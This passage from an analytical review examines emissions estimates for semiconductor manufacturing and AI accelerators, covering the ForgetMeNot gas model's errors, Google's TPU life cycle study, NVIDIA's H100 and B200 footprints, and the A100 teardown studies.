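*ForgetMeNot* aims to fill in the detail behind ACT's single figure for gases. It divides fluorinated emissions among 12 sources, including etching, chamber cleaning and heat-transfer fluids. For each source, the calculation is:

Emissions = wafers per chip × compound used per wafer × (1 − share recovered) × GWP

The user enters data about the fab, an older chip from the same fab and the new chip. The model scales the older chip's process to the new node. To go from 14 to 7 nm, for instance, it multiplies the number of etching steps by the square root of two, then reduces gas use by 20 percent to account for EUV. This method treats node names as measurements, although they no longer correspond to physical dimensions.

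The estimate for heat-transfer fluids is even stranger because it rises with the power rating of the finished chip. Except during testing, a fab's cooling systems remove heat from machines, not from working chips.

#### Calibration and the 5 percent agreement

Fabs do not publish how much gas each process step uses, so the paper derives the model's coefficients from emissions near a fab, as listed in the US Toxics Release Inventory and a European database. It subtracts the average for the surrounding ten miles, then uses public information about production to divide the remainder among chips and process steps.

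The paper reports that the model matches fab emissions to within 4.7 percent for four products: an Intel processor, an AMD processor, Samsung memory and a Micron drive. But the "actual" emissions in this test come from the same inventory and method used to calibrate the model, so we should expect them to agree even if the method assigns the wrong amount of gas to a chip. An independent test would use measurements of a fab's exhaust that were not used to set the coefficients.

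One of the four comparisons also uses the wrong fab. The paper says the AMD processor, an EPYC 7513, comes from Dresden, Germany, but TSMC makes its cores in Taiwan. The paper says elsewhere that AMD outsources production to TSMC.

#### An error in the worked example

The paper gives enough inputs to check its main example, an Intel processor with 112 cores and a die area of 5.7 square centimetres. Its results for the 12 sources add up to 73 kilograms of CO2e. It states that the fab recovers 90 percent of the compounds, so the formula should multiply by 0.1, but all 12 published results match multiplying by 0.9, to within 3 percent. For etching, the stated inputs give 2.7 kilograms, but the paper reports 24.6.

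With the correct factor, the total falls from 73 to about 8 kilograms. At the paper's yield of 80 percent, imec's N3 data imply direct emissions of 6.5 kilograms for the same area without abatement and 1.3 kilograms with full abatement. The published total is more than ten times imec's figure without abatement.

The example also assumes wafers 150 millimetres across, although fabs make 7 nm chips on 300-millimetre wafers, which have four times the area. For etching and several other sources, the formula includes die area twice, once in the number of wafers per chip and again in the gas used per wafer, so doubling a die's area would quadruple its etching emissions. The paper's results for a smaller, 32-core processor do not scale this way, so the software may differ from the printed equations.

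#### Does ACT leave out fluorinated gases?

ACT does account for fluorinated compounds, although the paper says that tools like it do not and that they mainly estimate carbon dioxide. The F in ACT's formula stands for emissions from process gases, and Gupta and colleagues name perfluorocarbons as an example. *Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models* (2023) describes the same term as covering SF6, NF3, CF4 and CHF3.

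Most of an ACT estimate usually comes from electricity, and so from carbon dioxide. In the 8-square-centimetre example, gases make up 9 percent of the total. ACT gives a single figure for all gases, so an engineer cannot use it to tell whether CF4 from etching or NF3 from cleaning is the larger problem. A more detailed gas model would help, but adding its results to ACT's would count the gases twice.

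The paper may make this mistake with its own data. It adds fluorinated emissions to "embodied carbon" figures based on Dell's product footprints, which normally already cover all greenhouse gases, including those from fabs.

#### Are fluorinated emissions a million times higher?

The paper states that fluorinated emissions from US electronics manufacturing have been six to seven orders of magnitude (one to ten million times) higher than embodied carbon in nearly every year since 2011. It cites EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects data on plants' direct emissions. The programme's carbon dioxide figures for fabs therefore cover fuel burned on site but not purchased electricity. This conflicts with the paper's definition of embodied carbon, which includes the energy used in manufacturing.

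But leaving out electricity cannot explain a factor of a million. Even if fluorinated emissions reached 6 million tonnes, the top of the paper's chart, that factor would put embodied carbon for the entire US industry at only 6 tonnes. That is about as much as making four N3 wafers emits, and far less than a single fab's boilers emit.

Company data suggest much smaller ratios. In 2020, before SK hynix began generating much of its own power, its fluorinated emissions were 23 times its direct carbon dioxide emissions. Carbon dioxide is the larger source when purchased electricity is included. In 2023 the company's location-based Scope 2 emissions were more than four times its fluorinated emissions.

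A mix-up between tonnes and millions of tonnes would produce an error of the right size, but the paper does not contain enough data to confirm this. The claim also contradicts the paper's results for individual products, in which fluorinated emissions are about three times embodied carbon for a 14 nm Intel processor and similar to it for memory. If the error in the recovery factor also affects the processor result, the ratio falls to about one third.

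### Totals for the whole industry

Gallagher and colleagues put chip manufacturing's emissions at 185 million tonnes of CO2e a year, or 0.5 percent of the world's 37 billion tonnes. They credit the estimate to a 2023 white paper by the Semiconductor Climate Consortium, an industry group within SEMI. The estimate covers fabs and their supply chains but not the electricity that chips use in operation.

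This total is hard to reconcile with the virtual fab's results. If the industry processes the equivalent of 120 million 300-millimetre wafers a year, 185 million tonnes comes to about 1,540 kilograms per wafer. That is more than imec's figure for an N3 wafer with full abatement, although most of the world's wafers use older processes with lower emissions. TSMC's Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2024 were about 750 kilograms per wafer. The consortium's figure probably includes parts of the supply chain that imec leaves out, such as machinery. Poor abatement at some fabs could add to the difference.

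Forecasts vary even more. Estimates attributed to TechInsights and the Semiconductor Climate Consortium put emissions in 2030 at 247 and 277 million tonnes, which would be 34 and 50 percent above 185 million. DIGITIMES cites a forecast that chipmaking emissions will quadruple within a decade, which would mean 740 million tonnes from the same starting point.

The forecasts of 247 and 277 million tonnes differ by only 12 percent. Counting purchased materials in one but not the other could explain the whole difference, since materials and waste make up 19 percent of an N3 wafer's footprint when the fab uses electricity of average carbon intensity. Forecasters also have to assume how many wafers fabs will make, how clean their electricity will be and how well abatement will work. The two totals could be close only because differences in these assumptions cancel out, or they could differ even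 though both are based on the same growth.

TechInsights sells access to its model, the *Manufacturing Carbon Module*, which covers more than 400 fabs and 900 processes from 2015 to 2035 and includes emissions from all three scopes. Its Scope 3 data cover more than 240 raw materials and chemicals. Customers can change over 2,500 inputs, including yield, abatement and grid intensity, so two customers can get different results for the same chip.

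The company checks the model against public company data, environmental databases and EPA's summary sheets. An outside body has also assured its methods under the international standard for product carbon footprints. These checks support the model more strongly than a comparison with the data used to calibrate it, but only subscribers can see how it calculates a figure for a particular fab.

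## Google's life cycle assessment of its TPU accelerators

Google designs the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips in its data centres, so it knows their die sizes and yields, which outside analysts have to guess. It used this knowledge in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, which Ian Schneider and colleagues at Google released in February 2025. The paper contains the first published manufacturing emissions of an AI accelerator and covers five TPU versions introduced between 2020 and 2024. Google connects eight v4i, v5e or v6e chips to one host computer, but four of the more powerful v4 or v5p chips.

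### What the study counts

The functional unit is one complete machine, made up of the trays that hold the TPUs and the host that feeds them data. The study leaves out racks, network equipment and separate storage. It assumes that a machine runs for six years.

To estimate manufacturing emissions, Schneider and colleagues took machines apart where parts lists and supplier data left gaps. For the chips, they entered Google's own die sizes, yields and abatement rates into imec's virtual fab. That model leaves out fab buildings and machinery, so Google's figures for chips probably do too. *How Google Cloud measures its climate impact through Life Cycle Assessment (LCA)* (Hegeman and Benecke, 2025) reports that Fraunhofer IZM, a German research institute, critically reviewed Google's general method.

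To estimate operational emissions, the study uses power readings that Google takes every five minutes across its TPU fleet. It scales up one month of readings to six years and adds 10 percent for cooling and other overheads. The chips' rated power was two to six times the power they actually drew, so using it would overstate operational emissions and understate manufacturing's share of the total.

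The study leaves out emissions from fuel extraction, power station construction and grid losses. For a sense of scale, Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists 718,000 tonnes of CO2e from fuel supply and grid losses in 2025, equal to a quarter of Alphabet's market-based Scope 2 emissions.

### One TPU v5e machine

A v5e machine has two accelerator trays with four TPUs each, and a host tray with an ordinary processor and 512 gigabytes of DRAM.

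| Part of the machine | kg CO2e per machine | kg CO2e per TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Two accelerator trays, 747 kg each | 1,494 | 187 |
| Host tray | 782 | 98 |
| Transport | 471 | 59 |
| **Total** | **2,747** | **343** |

A share of the data centre's construction adds another 59 kilograms per TPU, which brings the embodied total to 402.

In the table, transport accounts for 17 percent of the machine's emissions, mainly because the accelerator trays travel from Asia by air. The study's per-TPU figures imply that these trays cause more than 85 percent of the transport emissions. The host tray causes much less, partly because its metal parts cross the ocean by ship.

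The study gives 238 kilograms per TPU for making and transporting whole accelerator trays, not just the chips. The TPUs and their cooling parts cause 62 percent of a tray's manufacturing emissions, or 116 kilograms per TPU. The processor die alone probably causes far less. A v4i die is at most four square centimetres, and for that area at 7 nm, ACT's formula gives less than 10 kilograms with Taiwanese electricity. Dividing the 208 kilograms per TPU for the v4i's trays by the die's area would therefore greatly overstate the die's emissions per square centimetre.

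Memory accounts for about 38 percent of a machine's manufacturing emissions on average, counting the HBM beside the TPUs and the DRAM in the host. It also explains much of the growth in these emissions between TPU versions. Manufacturing emissions nearly doubled from v5e to v6e, mainly because Google tripled the host's DRAM to 1,536 gigabytes. From v4 to v5p, HBM capacity tripled but emissions from making the HBM rose by only 95 percent, so emissions per gigabyte fell by about a third. The study attributes this drop to denser memory.

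Google does not disclose many of the inputs behind these results, including the die sizes and nodes of v5e, v6e and v5p, the type of HBM in v6e, the amount of DRAM in three of the five hosts, and its yields and abatement rates. Outsiders can check whether the published figures add up, but they cannot rerun the fab model or test how much the results depend on yield.

### Emissions per chip and per computation

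Making newer TPUs causes more emissions, but they also do more work. To compare TPUs, Schneider and colleagues introduced compute carbon intensity (CCI), a machine's lifetime emissions divided by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) it performs. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, and an exaFLOP is a billion billion FLOPs.

| TPU | TPU trays (kg CO2e per chip) | Host (kg per chip) | Data centre construction (kg per chip) | Embodied total (kg per chip) | Embodied CCI (g per exaFLOP) |
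|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i (2020) | 208 | 119 | 59 | 386 | 114 |
| v5e (2023) | 238 | 106 | 59 | 402 | 103 |
| v6e (2024) | 323 | 260 | 109 | 692 | 38 |
| v4 (2020) | 366 | 210 | 117 | 693 | 79 |
| v5p (2023) | 585 | 299 | 218 | 1,101 | 58 |

The figures for trays and hosts include transport. From TPU v4i to v6e, embodied emissions rose 79 percent per chip but fell by two thirds per exaFLOP.

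CCI gives a quick estimate of a training run's emissions. The language model GPT-3 took about 314,000 exaFLOPs to train. On TPU v4, that would cause 107 tonnes of CO2e under market-based accounting, including 25 tonnes of embodied emissions, or 247 tonnes under location-based accounting.

The embodied part of CCI depends on how much computation the chips do as well as on how Google makes them. The study's figures imply that v6e chips averaged only about a tenth of their peak 16-bit speed, including idle time. If they did twice as much computation, embodied emissions per exaFLOP would halve with no change in manufacturing. Newer TPUs also tend to be in use more of the time than older ones, so Schneider and colleagues weighted their data to equalize time in use across the versions they compared. This reduced v6e's improvement over v4i from 74 to 66 percent.

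The gain can be smaller for a particular task. Across the fleet, CCI fell by 61 percent from v5e to v6e, but when the researchers ran two training jobs on both versions, emissions per training step fell by 39 percent for one and 27 percent for the other. The fleet average is therefore a rough guide to how much a customer would cut emissions by switching chips.

### The embodied share on cleaner electricity

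The study's summary attributes about 70 percent of lifetime emissions to operation under market-based accounting and about 90 percent under location-based accounting. In the detailed results, the shares are 74 to 80 percent and 89 to 91 percent, respectively. The market-based shares are lower because that method counts Google's purchases of carbon-free power.

A v6e uses about 15,700 kilowatt-hours in six years, including overheads and its share of the host. Multiplying this by different emission factors gives:

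| Electricity counted as | g CO2e per kilowatt-hour | Operation (kg per TPU) | Share of lifetime emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based, 2023 | 366 | 5,759 | 89% |
| Matched by hour and by grid, 2023 | 212 | 3,305 | 83% |
| Market-based, 2023 | 135 | 2,141 | 76% |
| 90 percent carbon-free in every hour and place | 31 | 509 | 42% |

The last row is a scenario based on regions where Google already exceeds 90 percent. Embodied emissions are 692 kilograms in all four rows. Operational emissions would equal embodied emissions if electricity emitted 44 grams per kilowatt-hour, slightly below the 52 grams that imec uses for French electricity.

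Cleaner power at the suppliers' factories would raise operation's share of emissions again. If the factories also reached 90 percent carbon-free electricity, the study estimates that manufacturing emissions would fall by 47 percent. It puts operation at around 50 percent of the total in that case, but its own figures imply nearly 60. This scenario is further off because most of the manufacturing takes place in Asia, where carbon-free power is scarcer.

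The results also depend on the assumed lifetime. If Google retired a v6e after four years, operation would make up 69 percent of the accelerator's market-based emissions instead of 76 percent, and embodied emissions per exaFLOP would rise by about 40 percent.

### Why company reports suggest the opposite

In *Chasing Carbon*, Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2020) concluded, mainly from company reports, that most emissions of data centre operators come from hardware, construction and other infrastructure. Facebook's Scope 3 emissions in 2019 were 5.8 million tonnes, 23 times its market-based Scope 2 emissions, and Google's ratio in 2018 was about 21. But Scope 3 also includes items such as business travel. Capital goods, the category for hardware and buildings, made up at most 48 percent of Facebook's Scope 3 emissions. At 48 percent, they would still be 11 times its Scope 2 emissions.

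In an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, David Patterson, who co-wrote the TPU study, gives three reasons for the disagreement. Company inventories usually count hardware emissions in full in the year of purchase, while a life cycle assessment spreads them over the hardware's life. Many companies also reduce their reported electricity emissions with certificates they buy separately from the power. Finally, Gupta and colleagues included storage and ordinary servers, which use less electricity than AI machines.

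#### How growth changes the inventory

A hypothetical company that uses only v6e chips and replaces each one after six years illustrates the first reason. Making and transporting each chip's share of a machine emits 583 kilograms of CO2e. Running it emits 357 kilograms a year under market-based accounting, or 960 under location-based. The example ignores data centre construction.

| How the company counts and buys | Hardware's share, market-based | Hardware's share, location-based |
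|---|---|---|
| Life cycle assessment | 21% | 9% |
| Inventory, constant purchases | 21% | 9% |
| Inventory, purchases grow 50 percent a year | 37% | 18% |
| Inventory, purchases double every year | 45% | 24% |
| Inventory, first year of a new fleet | 62% | 38% |

If a company buys the same number of chips every year, counting purchases in full doesn't change the ratio of hardware to electricity emissions. Each year's inventory includes one year's purchases and the electricity used by six years' worth of chips, which gives the same ratio as one chip over its lifetime. In a growing company, new purchases are larger relative to the fleet already running, so hardware makes up a larger share of the inventory.

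This explains a moderate gap well, such as the one Schneider and colleagues describe. They attribute about 25 percent of a TPU machine's lifetime emissions to manufacturing, while hardware manufacturing made up about 32 percent of Google's corporate emissions in 2023. But this cannot explain Facebook's figures. Even in the first year of a new fleet, hardware emissions are only 1.6 times the market-based emissions from electricity. Counting all of the data centre's construction in that year, instead of spreading it over 20 years, would raise the ratio to about 2.7, still far below Facebook's 11.

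Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Facebook's renewable energy purchases, which had cut its reported Scope 2 emissions to almost nothing by 2019. SIGARCH gives similar examples from 2023. Microsoft's emissions were 8.1 million tonnes when location-based and 0.4 million when market-based, and Google's were 9.3 million and 3.4 million.

The two studies' results are closer when calculated for the same electricity source. Gupta and colleagues also examined Intel and AMD data and found that manufacturing caused over 80 percent of hardware emissions if the chips ran on wind or solar power. Embodied emissions would make up 80 percent of a v6e's total at their value for wind, 11 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 52 percent at their value for solar, 41 grams. The main disagreement is therefore whether annual purchases of clean power justify treating a data centre as if it ran on wind.

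#### Alphabet's inventory for 2025

In Alphabet's latest inventory, the split between capital goods and market-based Scope 2 emissions is almost exactly the reverse of the result for a single TPU. Ernst & Young list 9.0 million tonnes for capital goods, including a small amount from customers' use of Alphabet's products. Market-based Scope 2 emissions were 2.8 million tonnes, so capital goods made up 76 percent of the two combined. With location-based Scope 2 emissions of 15.1 million tonnes, the share falls to 37 percent.

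The hardware figures in this inventory are consistent with the TPU study, because Alphabet calculates most of them with life cycle models of its own machines. Rapid growth explains part of the difference. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use rose 37 percent in 2025, while its emissions from electricity fell 3 percent. Its total emissions rose 18 percent, largely because of AI hardware manufacturing.

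The market-based emission factor also fell. Dividing Alphabet's Scope 2 emissions by its energy use gives about 64 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2025, less than half the 135 grams in the TPU study. At 64 grams, operation would cause about 59 percent of a v6e's lifetime emissions.

Individual regions differ widely from this average. Alphabet's purchases reduced its Scope 2 emissions by 93 percent in North America but by only 16 percent in the Asia-Pacific region. Under market-based accounting, manufacturing may already dominate the footprint of a TPU in the United States, while electricity still dominates for the same chip in much of Asia.

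#### Which method to use

An inventory is better for judging whether a company's emissions are rising. Factories release most of the manufacturing emissions before the machines are switched on, and spreading them over six years would have hidden much of Google's increase in 2025. But an inventory cannot show whether a typical machine causes more emissions in production or in use, because the answer would depend on how fast the company was growing.

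A life cycle assessment is better for comparing machines or deciding when to replace them. Suppose Google replaced v5e chips with v6e chips to do the same work. The emissions from making the v5e have already happened, so only those from its electricity count. At the market-based factor for 2023, these are 295 grams per exaFLOP, compared with 156 grams for making and running a v6e, so replacement would cut emissions by almost half. With 90 percent carbon-free electricity, the figures would be 67 and 65 grams, and replacement would barely change emissions.

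### Ironwood and the growing fleet

Google has since published results for Ironwood, its seventh TPU generation. Huang and Patterson (2026) report in *AI infrastructure efficiency* that Ironwood's CCI is 3.7 times better than v5p's. Embodied emissions make up 23 percent of Ironwood's total under market-based accounting and 8 percent under location-based accounting.

Google does not give Ironwood's embodied emissions in kilograms, but the percentages imply about 17 grams per exaFLOP, compared with 58 for v5p in the 2025 study. Since an Ironwood chip does about five times as much computation as a v5p, its embodied emissions are probably 30 to 50 percent higher.

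Part of Ironwood's advantage over v5p comes from an increase in v5p's reported emissions. The location-based operational figure for v5p was 605 grams per exaFLOP in the 2025 study but 712 in January 2026. Compared with the older figure, Ironwood's location-based improvement would be about 3.1 times. Lower utilisation, different workloads or changes in the weighting could explain the increase.

Huang and Patterson emphasise two other chips that did better, v5e and v6e, whose total CCI fell by 43 percent and 20 percent respectively in 15 months. They attribute the v5e reduction to a 72 percent increase in average utilisation. The hardware was the same, so keeping existing chips busy can reduce emissions per computation as much as a new design might.

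They also credit models that activate only some of their parameters for each calculation. Such models can reduce the emissions from answering a question by needing fewer FLOPs, but that does not in itself lower the emissions per FLOP. CCI also counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although the 8-bit operation is less precise and uses less energy. A fall in CCI therefore does not necessarily mean an equal fall in emissions per useful result.

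Total emissions can rise even when CCI improves greatly. Verheyden and Eeckhout's *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure* uses the TPU data to model a fleet in which v4i and v5e machines keep running after v6e arrives. If each generation handles the same amount of work, monthly emissions rise by 44 percent from v4i to v6e. If the work grows as fast as the computation used to train leading AI models, monthly emissions rise 359-fold.

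The second scenario is far from Google's actual growth, since Axios reports that the company's electricity use in 2025 was about 3.5 times its 2019 level. A realistic estimate would need to account for how many TPUs of each version are in service, but none of Google's publications on TPU emissions discloses those numbers.

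## NVIDIA's H100 and B200 footprints and independent estimates

Google keeps its TPUs in its own data centres, but NVIDIA sells most of its accelerators to other companies. Outside researchers can therefore take NVIDIA's hardware apart and compare their results with the manufacturer's. NVIDIA published carbon footprints for two products in 2025, and several research teams have made their own estimates. The totals are fairly close, but the estimates per gigabyte of memory differ by a factor of seven.

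### Two boards with eight GPUs each

NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* covers a board with eight H100 GPUs, the switch chips that connect them, and their cooling parts. The board does not include the CPUs, DRAM, drives and power supplies that a server also needs. A second NVIDIA summary covers the next-generation B200. Both footprints are cradle-to-gate.

| Source of emissions | H100 board (kg CO2e) | B200 board (kg CO2e) | Per H100 (kg) | Per B200 (kg) |
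|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 546 | 1,123 | 68 | 140 |
| GPUs and other chips | 332 | 643 | 42 | 80 |
| Cooling parts | 230 | 267 | 29 | 33 |
| Other components | 84 | 109 | 10 | 14 |
| Assembly | 113 | 127 | 14 | 16 |
| Transport of materials | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,312** | **2,274** | **164** | **284** |

Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and each B200 has 180. Memory emissions per gigabyte fell by 9 percent, from 0.85 to 0.78 kilograms, but memory emissions per board doubled because capacity more than doubled. Memory accounts for 60 percent of the increase in emissions from the H100 board to the B200 board.

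The consultancy WSP calculated the footprints, and an outside reviewer checked them against the international standard for product carbon footprints. Suppliers provided data for more than 90 percent of each board's weight, but weight is a poor measure of how much of the emissions the data cover. Most of the weight is metal, and eight H100 dies together weigh less than 20 grams, under a tenth of a percent of a 24-kilogram board. NVIDIA lists the GPUs, switch chips, cooling parts and circuit boards among the components with supplier data, but does not name memory, the largest source of emissions.

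WSP estimated fab emissions using the public version of imec's virtual fab and two commercial databases. NVIDIA does not disclose the yields, abatement rates or memory silicon areas behind the results, so outsiders cannot recalculate them. As a rough check on the processor, ACT's formula gives 18 to 25 kilograms for a die of this size made in Taiwan, depending on whether the calculation includes wasted silicon at the wafer's edge. NVIDIA's 42 kilograms per GPU is plausible, since it also covers packaging, the switch chips and many smaller chips.

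### How a 73 percent rise becomes a 24 percent fall

Making a B200 board causes 73 percent more emissions than making an H100 board, but NVIDIA emphasises the 24 percent fall in manufacturing emissions per unit of computation. For the 16-bit calculations common in AI, the rated speed rose from 16 to 36 petaflops (million billion operations per second), or 2.25 times. Dividing 1.73 by 2.25 gives 0.77, a fall of 23 percent, which differs from NVIDIA's figure because of rounding.

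In absolute terms, NVIDIA gives 0.66 grams of CO2e per exaFLOP for the H100 and 0.50 for the B200, based on all the operations a board performs in its lifetime. Four years of non-stop operation at the rated speed would reproduce both values almost exactly:

2,274,000 g ÷ (0.036 exaFLOPs per second × 126 million seconds) ≈ 0.50 g per exaFLOP

No board runs continuously at its rated speed for four years. The rating also assumes sparsity, which doubles the speed by skipping half of the multiplications when enough of a model's numbers are zero, but most training runs do not use it. A board that reached 40 percent of its speed without sparsity would emit five times as much per exaFLOP, 3.3 grams for the H100 and 2.5 for the B200. The percentage fall from the H100 to the B200 would be the same if both boards fell equally short of their ratings. But the absolute values are not comparable with Google's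 38 grams for a TPU v6e, which reflects the computation the chips actually did and includes the host computer and the building.

The percentage depends heavily on the type of calculation:

| Type of calculation | H100 board (petaflops) | B200 board (petaflops) | Change in manufacturing emissions per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, fastest mode | 0.54 | 0.30 | +216% |
| 32-bit | 0.54 | 0.60 | +56% |
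| 16-bit | 16 | 36 | −23% |
| Lowest precision available (8-bit on H100, 4-bit on B200) | 32 | 144 | −61% |

Climate models and other scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, and for them the B200 can be clearly worse than the H100 in manufacturing emissions. An AI company that can run its models with 4-bit numbers gains much more than 24 percent but loses some precision.

NVIDIA says the most notable reductions were in emissions from cooling parts, chips and memory. Emissions from all three rose per board but fell per 16-bit operation, by 48 percent for cooling parts, 14 percent for chips and 9 percent for memory. Cooling parts cause only 18 percent of the H100 board's emissions but contributed more to the overall fall than chips and memory combined. The improvement therefore came more from fitting more computing power under a similar amount of metal than from cleaner chipmaking.

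### Taking an A100 apart

The A100, released in 2020, was the most widely used GPU for AI training until late 2023. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) assessed the 40 GB version using broken cards from cloud providers. They first separated a card into its casing, heatsink, circuit board, power modules and main chip, which combines the processor die with the memory. They then dissolved the power modules' packaging in hot sulphuric acid to measure the dies inside.

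They then analysed which elements the parts contained. They ground up each group except the casing, heated it to 500 °C to break down the plastics, and dissolved samples of the powder in three different acid mixtures. An instrument heated the solutions in a plasma and identified each metal by the light it gave off. The researchers used the results to correct the metal quantities in commercial life cycle databases, and added an allowance for metal lost in manufacturing, which was smaller for more expensive metals.

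The study covers 16 impact categories, including climate change, water use, several kinds of toxicity and metal depletion. Making one card emits 127.6 kilograms of CO2e. The main chip accounts for 82 percent of this, the circuit board for 6 percent and the heatsink for 4 percent. Disposal and air transport to the data centre raise the total to 141 kilograms.

Correcting the metals increased the card's contribution to mineral and metal depletion by 33 percent but its carbon footprint by less than 2 percent. Falk and colleagues take this to confirm earlier carbon estimates of about 150 kilograms, which relied on indirect data. The confirmation is weak because most of a chip's emissions come from electricity and gases that leave no trace in the product, so a teardown cannot measure them. For these emissions, the researchers still relied on a database value per square centimetre of die. Replacing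 the database's values for the main chip with imec's changed the chip's carbon footprint by around 50 percent, or some 50 kilograms per card.

### GPT-4 and the copper heatsink

Falk and colleagues applied their results to the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, which they assumed took 57 million GPU-hours in Iowa. OpenAI has not published that number, so they relied on unofficial estimates. They also assumed that each card drew 400 watts continuously for three years, and left out servers, networks and cooling.

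On these assumptions, using the cards caused 96.8 percent of the climate impact. The study's comparison with a sustainable annual budget per person implies a total of roughly 9,800 tonnes of CO2e. The training used up the equivalent of 2,170 cards, and making them emitted about 280 tonnes. But manufacturing caused 94.5 percent of the impact from toxic substances that can cause cancer.

In Falk and colleagues' breakdown by component, the heatsink, which is 98 percent copper, causes 91 percent of the cancer toxicity of making a card. Mining and processing copper can release toxic by-products, including metals in drainage water. In one passage, Falk and colleagues attribute the cancer toxicity to the complex chemistry of chipmaking instead, which contradicts their own breakdown.

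Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l’intelligence artificielle*, a follow-up study for ADEME, the French environment agency. They attribute only about 0.2 percent of the cancer toxicity to the processor and memory. They also assessed the Titan RTX, a gaming card whose processor die is nearly as large as the A100's. Making the Titan RTX causes only 4 percent as much cancer toxicity as making the A100, mainly because its heatsink has a much smaller effect, so the result depends far more on the metal around the chip than on the silicon.

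The heatsink also causes 86 percent of the freshwater eutrophication (the over-fertilisation of rivers and lakes) and 80 percent of the metal depletion from manufacturing the card. Fabs matter more for water consumption. Lees-Perasso and colleagues attribute 36 scarcity-weighted cubic metres to the A100's main chip. The weighting factor cannot exceed 100, so this figure implies actual consumption of at least 360 litres.

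The 94.5 percent share also doesn't show the scale of the toxicity, which the study measures in estimated additional cases of disease. One card accounts for 0.000037 cases of cancer, or one case per 27,000 cards. By the same method, training GPT-4 caused less than a tenth of a case. These estimates are very uncertain, and the European Commission's assessment method places the toxicity model in its least reliable class. The chip's low toxicity may also partly reflect missing data, because an assessment counts only the substances in its database, so the result doesn't establish that fabs cause little toxic harm.

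### A formula for any graphics card

Tearing down every new card would take too long, so Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, use a formula with two inputs, the area of the processor die and the amount of memory:

Card footprint (kg CO2e) = 1.97 × die area (cm²) + 1.84 × memory (GB) + 33.4

The first factor comes from Intel processors made at 14 nm in Ireland in 2016 and 2017. For memory, the researchers divide 3.45 kilograms per square centimetre of silicon by a density of 1.88 gigabytes per square centimetre. The constant of 33.4 kilograms comes from the A100 and covers the casing, heatsink, circuit board and upstream transport.

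Morand and colleagues report 225 kilograms for an H100 and compare this with NVIDIA's 164. But the comparison is between cards with different amounts of memory. With an H100's die of 8.14 square centimetres, the formula gives:

| Memory | Processor (kg) | Memory (kg) | Everything else (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 16 | 147 | 33 | 197 |
| 96 GB | 16 | 177 | 33 | 226 |

The published memory figure is 176 kilograms, so the researchers must have assumed 96 gigabytes of memory. Some H100s have that much, but NVIDIA's footprint is for 80-gigabyte cards. With 80 gigabytes, the estimated total is 197 kilograms, which is 20 percent above NVIDIA's figure instead of 37 percent.

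#### What the formula can say about trends

Morand and colleagues applied the formula to 174 NVIDIA workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024. The estimated carbon footprint per card rose from around 50 to around 200 kilograms. Footprints very likely did increase, since dies grew and memory capacity rose by about 30 percent a year. But the formula uses a fixed silicon area per gigabyte, so it overstates the growth in emissions from memory, which has become denser. It also leaves out the move to newer nodes, which raises emissions per square centimetre of processor. These errors have opposite effects, but memory accounts for far more of a recent card's footprint than the processor does.

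The researchers also found that metal depletion per card stayed mostly constant. This follows from their formula, which gives every card the same fixed amount, and that amount makes up nearly all of the metal depletion. A study of how heatsinks and circuit boards changed over the decade could reach a different conclusion.

Morand and colleagues combined the formula with sales estimates from the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 had a footprint of 698,000 tonnes of CO2e, with a range of 430,000 to 1,074,000. If most of these cards were H100s, using NVIDIA's figure of 164 kilograms per card instead of 225 would lower the central estimate to about 510,000 tonnes. The 698,000-tonne estimate is only 0.4 percent of the 185 million tonnes that an industry group attributes to all chip manufacturing.

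### The disagreement over memory

According to NVIDIA, memory accounts for 42 percent of the H100 board's footprint. Morand and colleagues read the A100 study as splitting the footprint between processor and memory roughly 90 to 10. The ADEME study gives separate figures for the GH200, a module that combines an H100 with a CPU. The table leaves out the CPU and its memory.

| Estimate | GPU memory (GB) | Emissions from GPU memory (kg) | Per gigabyte (kg) | Share of total |
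|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lees-Perasso and colleagues, GH200 | 90 | 23 | 0.25 | 14% |
| NVIDIA, H100 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 42% |
| NVIDIA, B200 | 180 | 140 | 0.78 | 49% |
| Morand and colleagues, A100 | 40 | 74 | 1.84 | 60% |
| Morand and colleagues, H100 | 96 | 176 | 1.84 | 78% |

Similar totals are poor evidence for Morand and colleagues' model when the processor and memory figures differ this much. For the A100, their formula gives 123 kilograms, within 3 percent of the 126 kilograms in the ADEME study, and they count this as support for the model. But the formula assigns 16 kilograms to the processor and 74 to memory, while the teardown studies assign most of the emissions to the processor. Their estimate for the part of the GH200 in the table also comes to about 164 kilograms, the same as NVIDIA's figure per H100, although the estimate for memory is a third of NVIDIA's and the estimate for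 the processor is twice NVIDIA's.

#### Boundaries

Differences in scope explain some of the gap in shares. NVIDIA's figure per GPU includes an eighth of the main board, the switch chips and the final assembly, while Falk and colleagues assessed a single card. NVIDIA also reports 29 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per GPU for cooling parts, six times the A100 study's figure for its heatsink. Weight alone probably doesn't explain this, because the H100 board weighs only twice as much per GPU as an A100 card (3 kilograms compared with 1.5). NVIDIA used suppliers' data on the energy needed to make the cooling parts, so its figure may cover more of the manufacturing.

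None of this affects the emissions from a gigabyte of memory, which should be similar whatever else is on the board. The difference must come from how each team counted silicon and what emissions it assigned to each square centimetre.

#### Counting the stacked dies

A stack of high-bandwidth memory typically contains eight or more dies, though it looks like a single die from above. Lees-Perasso and colleagues measured the six memory stacks in an A100 at 11.5 by 7.5 millimetres each, or 5.2 square centimetres in total. Multiplying that total by the number of dies in a stack would give a memory area several times that of the processor.

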